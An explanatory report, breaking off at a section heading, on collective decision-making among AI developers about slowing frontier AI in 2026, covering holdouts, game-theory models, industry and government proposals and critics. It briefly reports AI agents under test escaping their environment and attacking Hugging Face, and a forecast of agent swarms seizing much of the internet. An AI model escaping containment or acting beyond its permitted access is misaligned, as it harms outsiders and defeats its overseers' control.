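# Collective decision-making among AI developers when one party can block joint action

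## How one party can block joint action

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In December 2026, the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (also called SpaceXAI), which Elon Musk's SpaceX now owns. Microsoft, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada also train their own models. Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these are closing the gap with American models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The governments of the United States and China matter most because the leading developers work under one or the other.

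Joint action is a step that several developers or states take together, such as passing on a warning, adopting a standard or pausing work. Nobody can order all of them to take part, so a party that declines has a good deal of power over the rest, whether it declines out of rivalry or because it thinks the plan is bad.

### Shared risks and private costs

A failure at one AI developer can harm people who have never dealt with it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. He reports similar though milder incidents at Anthropic. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over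 much of the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, and he gives no calculation for it, but such damage would clearly fall mostly on outsiders.

Misuse poses a similar problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) points out that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer chose. Attackers can choose which model to use, so strict safeguards at four companies achieve little if a fifth offers an equally capable model without them. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

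The losses from caution, by contrast, fall on whoever is cautious. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that a company that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

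Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but whether it is one depends on how developers rank the possible outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma between two developers, each ranks racing while the other slows as 4 (best), slowing together as 3, racing together as 2 and slowing alone as 1 (worst). Each then does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other slows and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race and get 2, although they could both have got 3 by slowing together.

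Suppose instead that each developer would rather slow together than win a dangerous race, which swaps the top two ranks. Each developer now does better by slowing if its rival slows (4 against 3), but still does better by racing if its rival races (2 against 1). Game theorists call this an assurance game because each developer lacks assurance that the other will slow.

Public statements fit the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development on a single Saturday in September 2026. These statements are weak evidence, though, because a company that meant to race would have every reason to say the same thing. The two games also call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone races without anyone having to block joint action, and only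 a penalty or a payment changes that. In an assurance game, most parties are ready to slow down, but a single party that prefers to race, or is merely suspected of it by the others, can keep them all racing.

### Four kinds of blocking

A veto is a member's power, under a body's rules, to stop a decision the other members want. Before a rocket launch, for example, each station answers in turn, and one "no-go" keeps the rocket on the ground.

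Most blocking in AI needs no such power, because a party can become a holdout by refusing to join. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the US and Chinese governments, Google, and Meta among those that had not signed the Paris declaration when six states and ten companies announced their support in November 2026.

A party that has joined an agreement may still withdraw when the agreement starts to work against its interests. A laboratory facing a halt that puts years of work at stake could leave the contract or move the work to a country where the contract does not apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer this as a scenario and cite no case of it among AI developers.

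The last kind of block is prohibition by an outside authority, which can stop an agreement that every participant wants. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports on a September 2026 antitrust suit claiming that the four companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. A US court could block such an agreement if it accepted that claim. The suit itself does not prove that the agreement exists or that it would be unlawful.

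The rocket example can mislead because a veto favours whatever happens when nobody decides anything. A rocket stays on the ground by default, so a "no-go" stops the dangerous activity. AI development continues by default, so a veto within a group of developers that wanted to slow down would stop the slowdown. A party that opposes restraint can therefore block it by continuing to work, without needing a majority or an argument.

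### When a refusal is fatal

The effect of a refusal on a plan depends on what the plan needed from the party that refuses. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon came to the White House but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). This had little effect because each signatory promised to set up its own internal controls and hire an outside auditor, and the lack of an audit at Amazon does not make Google's any worse.

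A party may refuse one plan without opposing joint action in general, so a different plan may win it back. Microsoft did sign the Paris declaration, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Google and Meta signed in Washington but did not sign the Paris declaration.

A party can also block a plan without having a vote on it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes three companies preparing a standards body without government oversight. According to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language article that relays the same outlet's unnamed informants, the companies had first wanted a public-private regulator. The White House had considered the idea and drafted an order for it, but the plan stalled after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, objected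 in public. If the informants are right about the cause, two companies stopped the plan by persuading the White House, the one party whose signature it needed. The three companies then went ahead on a smaller scale without Meta.

A refusal does the most damage when the plan consists entirely of what the holdout refuses to do. For example, a limit on how fast the frontier advances fails if a developer at the frontier ignores it. One refusal can also release all the other developers from their commitments if they promised to slow down only on condition that everyone did. BetaKit similarly questions what effect the Paris declaration can have without the two countries that lead the field.

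The holdout may still be right. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down in the United States might give China the lead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs agree that AI needs to slow for safety but object to a private deal between profit-seeking companies, which they say "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Critics of the planned standards body worry that it will raise a barrier against smaller competitors, especially open-model developers. Even Amodei, the best-known advocate of a slower pace, would refuse a full stop because he considers it infeasible. He also considers it undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop the technology first and because he expects great benefits from AI.

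### Three kinds of joint action

Sharing warnings burdens participants less than other forms of joint action. The companies behind the Paris declaration promised early warnings of trouble, and the United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A developer that gives a warning uses staff time, loses some reputation, and may reveal a weakness that an attacker could use, but the warning helps whoever receives it. Two developers can begin immediately, and a third that stays out harms mainly itself, although its incidents remain hidden from the others.

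Adopting a common standard demands more of developers. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body would be modeled on the US self-regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. 李 writes that it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, and that it is planned to launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. Members would pay for tests and might have to hold back a product that fails one. They would also have to agree on who counts as a frontier developer, which is as much a commercial question as a technical one. The first round of evaluations would probably exclude Meta and many developers of open models.

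The White House accord is among the least demanding in this class. It set no penalties, as Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* observed, and at first it had no deadlines either. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

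Pacing or pausing development costs the most. Pacing deliberately slows gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, while a pause stops some of the work outright. Both delay the products that are supposed to pay for the computers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a press estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. Developers can evidently afford short delays, since Anthropic put off a major training run by at least six weeks that November without waiting for its rivals, but a long delay would be harder to afford.

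The more that companies must give up for a joint action, the easier it is to block, mainly because a holdout gains more. A company that stays silent while others share warnings wins no customers by it, but one that keeps training while others stop gains on them every week. The willing parties know this and will hold back only if the holdout does too, so one refusal can block the whole action.

A slowdown is also harder to check than the sharing of warnings, because a company can tell whether a warning has arrived but cannot tell from outside whether a rival has slowed its training. *Pacing the Frontier* says the tools to check this do not yet exist and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. Amodei proposes making promises verifiable through embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff.

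Slowing development also adds parties that can block an agreement. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that developers do not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on consistent safety requirements. But Amodei expects that some forms of coordination on pace will be "legally challenging" and will need government support, in which case the consent of every developer would not be enough. President Trump responded by calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware.

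### Who has standing authority

Standing authority is a permanent legal power to give developers orders and penalise them for disobeying. Several bodies have part of this power. The EU's 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine a developer that does not comply. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents or face civil penalties, but it does not let the state halt a model. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a public service that breaks them. Courts can forbid conduct and award damages, but only after someone brings a case.

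The gap is widest at the federal level in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, already tests some models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Amodei proposed a federal law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. He argued that only legislation would secure wide compliance.

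Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that companies, capital and countries are arranged so that nobody can say no on behalf of everyone. They separate the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and find no structure that connects the three. Companies build and decide, outside evaluators can check and warn, investors mostly reward speed, and governments can regulate only within their borders.

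The paper's best support is a comparison with banking. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic announced get a desk and a right to publish, but none of those three things. According to the paper, no laboratory appears to have described who outside the company can stop anything, a claim any company could refute by naming the person.

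The rest of the evidence is weaker. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. This is evidence of slow recognition inside one company, but little evidence of who could have refused. The paper also collects fifty older mechanisms for refusing or stopping an action, from the Roman tribunes to the stop cord on a Toyota assembly line, and finds that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But the authors chose the fifty themselves, and such a list is unlikely to include rules that somebody tried and then dropped. Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

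The claim holds for the world as a whole but less well inside Europe, where the European Commission can order a model off the market. That order covers sale and use, so a developer could still train the same model in Texas. A universal authority to stop work would also have drawbacks. The paper concedes that a low threshold for stopping would disrupt safe work and a high one would allow dangerous work to continue.

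Competitors have sometimes gained authority over one another by agreement. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks policed one another through a clearing house. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it inspected members rumoured to be in trouble, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed inspection. An expelled bank lost access to the system the others used to settle payments. So far, an AI developer that stays outside a standards body loses nothing comparable.

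## The 2026 call for slower AI development and the refusals

### The employees' statement

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone who wanted another two years at full speed could sign without contradiction.

The signatories included senior people at rival AI developers. Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed for Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed. Fortune also lists Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. There were 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the count later rose to more than 1,200.

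In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the letter's request ought to be uncontroversial. He reasoned that nobody knows how AI will develop and that in many possible futures somebody will need to slow it down, which takes cooperation between companies and ultimately between governments. He thinks that without groundwork, the slowdown will either fail or come about by much worse means.

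The signatories agreed on the tools but much less on when to use them. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company but, in wording quoted by Mowshowitz, placed the need "at some point in the future". Amodei decided within seven weeks that the time had come. Zhao's signature did not commit Meta, and Meta's chief executive soon argued that the industry needed no agreement.

### Amodei's three steps

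*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, explains why Amodei changed his mind. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for alignment risks would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

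The attack on Hugging Face was one reason for the change. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. Amodei believes it has drastically sped up progress since the summer and, left unchecked, could produce results faster than people can learn to understand and control them.

His plan has three steps, which need not follow strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who confirm that it keeps its safety commitments.
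2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* adds that the second step includes an antitrust waiver and the third has four escalating levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

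The top level seems inconsistent with Amodei's view that stopping AI development is undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei would, he is in an assurance game and fears only stopping alone; otherwise, he is a potential holdout from the most demanding version of joint action.

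Anthropic took the first step, which required no one else's consent. The second requires the other developers' consent, and the third requires the Chinese government's. Amodei wants regulation to bind companies that are unwilling, and he called on governments to make the other frontier developers match Anthropic's first step. In the essay's sequel, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that Mowshowitz finds conclusive. But a federal law must pass Congress and normally needs the president's signature, so regulation depends on a government that may also be unwilling.

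Verifying a limit on the rate of progress is a separate problem. Amodei takes SALT, the Cold War talks that led the United States and the Soviet Union to cap their missiles, as his model. The New Indian Express objects that a satellite can count missiles but cannot distinguish a data centre where an AI is training its successor from one where it is answering users' questions. It notes that the 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where nobody could detect them from a distance. The objection is strong against a deal with China but weaker against a limit on American developers, because embedded evaluators would be on site.

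### What the endorsements covered

The New Indian Express reported that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, but they did not all endorse the same thing. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, only Sam Altman made a commitment, which was that OpenAI, too, would admit independent evaluators. Altman thus accepted the first step in practice but the need for pacing only in principle.

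Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The post expressed full agreement but made no commitment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, but he heads only one part of Google, and his support did not bind the company to a slower schedule.

Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, xAI and Google would gain from any slowdown that held the leaders back, so their support is weaker evidence than Altman's that a company would accept a disadvantage.

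Google has kept releasing models quickly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's campaign, counts four frontier models in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Release dates are a poor guide to the pace of training, because a company may release a model months after training it. Still, Hassabis's endorsement had no visible effect on Google's releases.

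### The case that no agreement is necessary

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that liability and competition already give each laboratory reason to make its AI safe, and that each can do so without the others. His argument has considerable merit. A developer whose agents break into another company's servers may have to pay for the damage, and its customers can move to a rival with safer agents. A developer that has doubts about its next model can hold it back without asking anyone. An agreement takes time to negotiate, and a common pace would slow careful developers along with careless ones.

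Nvidia's Jensen Huang similarly argued that market forces are enough. Developers train their models on Nvidia's chips, so a slower pace could reduce the company's sales. That is a reason to examine his argument closely, but it does not make it wrong.

Events since September have supported part of this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training that autumn without a pact. Amodei advocates regulation but relies on market forces more than one might expect. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies that lost out. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks people underestimate its strength. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators fits the pattern, although Mowshowitz reports that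 neither company has since given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised.

Amodei disagrees with Zuckerberg about whether these pressures are enough. He wants to keep liability at full strength, so that a developer that obeyed every regulation could still owe damages if it failed to take reasonable care. But he rejects the claim that liability alone can ensure safety. Courts award damages only after the harm, and victims can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. The New Indian Express put the expected value of Anthropic's stock-market listing above two trillion dollars, so Anthropic might survive a claim for hundreds of billions, but a smaller developer could not. No company could compensate people for a permanent loss of control over AI, so the threat of a lawsuit does the least to deter companies from risking the worst harms.

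Competition has a different weakness, because customers can punish a company only for products they use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and no customer had bought them. Customers also reward the company with the most capable model, which gives each developer a reason to hurry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that their September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They add that they increasingly make serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

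Zuckerberg and Huang deny that managing AI risk requires an agreement, a position they can hold while accepting that the risk is shared. They are probably right about precautions that serve a developer's own commercial interest, such as fixing a fault that would drive customers away. Their position is harder to defend for pacing, because a developer that slows down loses ground to competitors while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Two companies have shown that a developer can bear that loss for some weeks, but neither liability nor competition gives it much reason to do so for a year.

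### Washington

President Trump dismissed the fear of AI as a hoax and, within 72 hours of the essay, asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, The New Indian Express reports. The serious argument in his question is that people rarely lobby for their own ruin, so the executives either do not believe their warnings or expect to benefit from the rules.

The newspaper responds by citing the economist George Stigler's paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, which argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Stigler's theory supports Trump's suspicion about motives, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, since a company can profit from a rule against a real hazard. Investigators at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also documented the attack on Hugging Face without relying on any chief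 executive's forecast.

Besides calling the risk a hoax, Trump said in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins." His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". On this view, a slowdown could be dangerous even if the risks of AI are real.

The New Indian Express examines these remarks with a model of a two-player race from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the group behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The model has four inputs: how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how much a loss of control would cost, and how uncertain the players are that there is a prize to win. Depending on these, the players end up in one of four situations:

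- Both pause.
- Both race.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will exploit it.
- The leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up.

If whoever wins AI wins everything, the winner's gain is at its maximum, which shrinks the room for a rational agreement more than any other change to the inputs. Trump and Bessent believe the winner takes everything, so refusal is reasonable for them. It would be reasonable for Beijing too if Chinese leaders believed the same.

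According to the newspaper, Amodei's plan assumes that the laggard would sprint, and tries to stop it by restricting China's access to advanced chips. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to expect greater harm from a catastrophe. The newspaper therefore faults the September essay for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. This contrast may be too sharp, because a chip shortage would also widen the leader's advantage, another input to the model.

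Amodei replies that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Much of the dispute depends on the size of that lead. Freedom Bunker relays his estimate that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model may be used to help build its successors. If a 90-day wait delayed all progress by 90 days, it would use up between a quarter and a half of the lead. The actual delay would be shorter, since people and older models could continue the research in the meantime, but the wait would recur with each big advance. Trump's worry about China therefore has some basis in Amodei's own figures.

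The US government's position could change after the Democrats' sweeping victories in the November midterm elections. The Straits Times article *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* predicts that the incoming Congress will take up AI safety rules and perhaps clash with Trump, who still opposes broad restrictions. He can veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

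### Beijing

The Chinese reaction was hostile for a different reason. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut China out of the global governance of AI. Alberto quotes this passage in a newsletter and also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but the newsletter is weak evidence that Xi used it.

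This objection concerns the terms of the deal, which give it some support. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The sequel also backs three bills in Congress meant to restrain China by means other than racing it. From Beijing, that looks like a request to accept permanent second place. The policy may also fail to restrain China. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the 2022 controls on advanced chips drove China to spend billions on its own chip industry.

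The Global Times passage does not dispute that AI might escape human control, and Beijing's steps with Washington towards an incident hotline show that it does not refuse all joint action. Beijing's objection is to the export controls in Amodei's plan, which help to make the plan tolerable in Washington. Removing them might win China's support but lose the remaining American support.

### The charge of a cartel

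Some critics agree that much of the danger is real but object to the people who want to manage it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks more acute. But he points out that Amodei's company is winning that competition and was preparing to go public. Even if Amodei's concern is sincere, Karpf sees no reason to let the industry police itself or to give him so much power.

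Amodei's own wording gives such critics some support. He writes in the September essay that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows down together, whoever is ahead stays ahead. This makes joint action appealing to a cautious developer, but it looks like a cartel to a competitor further behind.

Others object to regulation itself. The Washington Examiner argues that rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size would shut out a start-up with ten employees, and that the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from small companies. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules aimed at laboratories with large legal teams would let those incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also complains that the essay, which discusses AI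 alignment at length, never addresses how to align the officials with the power to shut AI down.

The example of the tiny start-up is weak, because ten people cannot afford frontier training and a law limited to frontier models would not apply to them. The objection is stronger for a company just below the frontier, which would face the full cost of compliance as it began to compete with the leaders. Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer, because an agency that can extend a waiting period can favour one developer over another, and Amodei's plan depends entirely on that agency's judgement.

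Suspicion of Anthropic in particular predates the September essay. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to shape the rules in its own favour. Critics found new material in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. UA.News reports that one of Anthropic's top lobbyists then promised to revise the section on whether federal rules would override state laws. In the November essay, Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. This is some evidence against Sacks's charge, because an incumbent seeking favourable rules would more likely want a single weak federal standard. However, Amodei wrote the essay after the leak.

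Amodei had already replied to the general accusation in August. He said it was a false choice between letting AI spread freely and using regulation to confine it to a few chosen companies and politicians. He noted that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a restraint on corporate power. The economist Alex Tabarrok defends him on other grounds. He says real capture of regulators takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas the debate over AI is public and the public is wary of the industry. The leaked draft counts against this defence, because Congress had it before the public did.

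The critics' remedies also conflict. Karpf's objection to private power suggests a need for public rules, but Le Pogam and the Washington Examiner distrust public rules too. A law would answer the complaint that competitors are making a private pact but strengthen the complaint that incumbents are using the state. These objections show that a proposal for joint action needs rules about who sets the limits, and that the companies with the most to gain should not be the only ones to write those rules. They do not show that the risk is unreal or that each company can manage it alone.

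### From essays to proposed limits

Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns on 6 September, six days before Amodei's essay. On 22 November he made the argument more concrete by proposing common limits that developers would commit to not crossing until they could monitor and understand AI better. Altman backed the new proposal. Pachocki suggests that before crossing a limit, developers might, for example, have to show an alternative to today's practice of reading a model's reasoning steps for signs of bad behaviour, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

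A joint limit needs a common measure, and Pachocki suggests perplexity, among others. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and lower is better. Exame gives the logarithm of OpenAI's results as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are e^0.99 ≈ 2.7 and e^0.91 ≈ 2.5. On average, GPT-4's predictions would then be about as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear when the logarithm is between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, though he does not know which capabilities. He extrapolated this range and does not propose it as the limit.

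The measure would be easy to dispute. Each laboratory tests on different data, and OpenAI used a sample of its own internal code, which outsiders cannot inspect. Techniques applied after the main training run can also make a model more capable without changing its perplexity, so a developer could stay under the limit and still improve its models. Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories are hard to compare and wants common evaluation standards for that reason.

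On 30 November Altman and Brockman extended the idea to limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. They reason that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the two do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

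Amodei's second essay, which appeared a few hours earlier, is more specific because it describes a law. He wants risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a brake on the most capable models. The law could apply this brake by capping the computing power that developers devote to capability, or by forbidding them to train and deploy models above a certain level without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second method, with an agency setting the thresholds. This method resembles OpenAI's proposal, and he has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. The main difference, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes, is that decisions would be made by agreement among the laboratories in OpenAI's plan and by law in Anthropic's.

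Neither company has accepted a joint limit on pace, and no other developer had publicly done so by early December 2026. Pachocki's essay announced no agreement between companies, and OpenAI has not yet put numbers on the limits it wants others to share. Anthropic's measures bind only Anthropic. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Amodei says the wait could grow. The current wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he wants the law to impose on everyone.

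Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman has suggested discussing perplexity as part of the work on common standards that companies promised in the White House accord. Meta and Nvidia also signed that accord, so the talks would include two companies whose chief executives have argued that no such agreement is necessary.

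## When restraint by only some developers reduces the risk

Cautious developers can still hold back, alone or in small groups, without an agreement that covers everyone. How much this reduces the risk depends on how the risk arises. For some risks, each developer that holds back removes its own share of the danger, but for others, a single holdout can cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

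### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied the same problem with public goods, which are benefits that reach everyone in a community whether or not they helped to pay. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, describes three ways in which separate efforts can combine:

- Under the sum rule, the community gets the total of everyone's efforts.
- Under the weakest-link rule, it gets only as much as the smallest effort provides, as with the links of a chain.
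- Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as the largest effort provides.

Suppose three developers make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, and the one making an effort of 5 then drops to zero. If the community's protection depends on the sum of their efforts, it falls from 16 to 11, a loss of about a third. If it depends on the smallest effort, it falls from 2 to 0, and the community loses all of it. If it depends on the largest effort, it stays at 9.

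Accidents inside companies roughly follow the sum rule. A developer that securely contains its test agents prevents its own accidents, even if a competitor takes no such care. Misuse is closer to the weakest-link rule because attackers can choose the model with the poorest safeguards. Safety research can follow the best-shot rule. If one developer found and published a reliable way to detect deception in a model, all the others could use it. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, puts defence against asteroids in the same class, since one country can protect the rest.

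Limiting the pace of the frontier follows the weakest-link rule among frontier developers, because the frontier moves as fast as the fastest of them. Real cases often don't fit this rule exactly. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) extends the theory to "weaker-link" goods, where low efforts count for more than high ones but do not alone determine the outcome. Misuse may be one of these cases, because an attacker limited to a less capable model may fail or take longer.

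Hirshleifer says that under the weakest-link rule each individual has a veto, although no voting rule grants it. Yet he finds that people provide too little of a public good mainly under the best-shot rule. The weakest-link rule makes the shortfall smaller than usual because nobody can rely on the efforts of others when their own shortfall lowers the total. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this and found the least free riding where the theory predicted it. This is encouraging for pacing, but the comparison is limited because an AI developer gains customers when its rivals slow down, whereas nobody in a weakest-link game profits from the low efforts of others.

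### Two developers and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add this rivalry and ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention.

In the model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The frontier is the capability of the leading firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so a racing firm's capability always grows faster than the threshold.

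A disaster can occur only while the frontier is above the threshold. It could then happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs if it has not occurred already, either stays constant or grows as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety work catches up.

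A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. When the two race side by side, each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate r and ignores the harm a disaster would do to others.

Fudenberg and Koh then look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies that neither firm can improve on by changing its own. In their main result the firms respond only to the current capabilities and threshold. What they find depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as profitable as it is under the actual risk:

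- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two tied firms on the threshold for good.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

The cutoffs are easiest to understand with a constant hazard. A leader that slows from full speed to g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival never slows, slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard it avoids is larger than this loss. If both firms slow, each also avoids the losses that its rival's progress would have caused, so each gives up a net of only (1 − g)(α − β).

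Between the cutoffs, the firms are in the assurance game described earlier, so mutual suspicion can trap them in a race. Below the lower cutoff, both earn more by racing, so neither wants an agreement to slow down. Any restraint then has to come from something other than the profits in the model, such as a law or liability for harm to outsiders.

### The leader's pause

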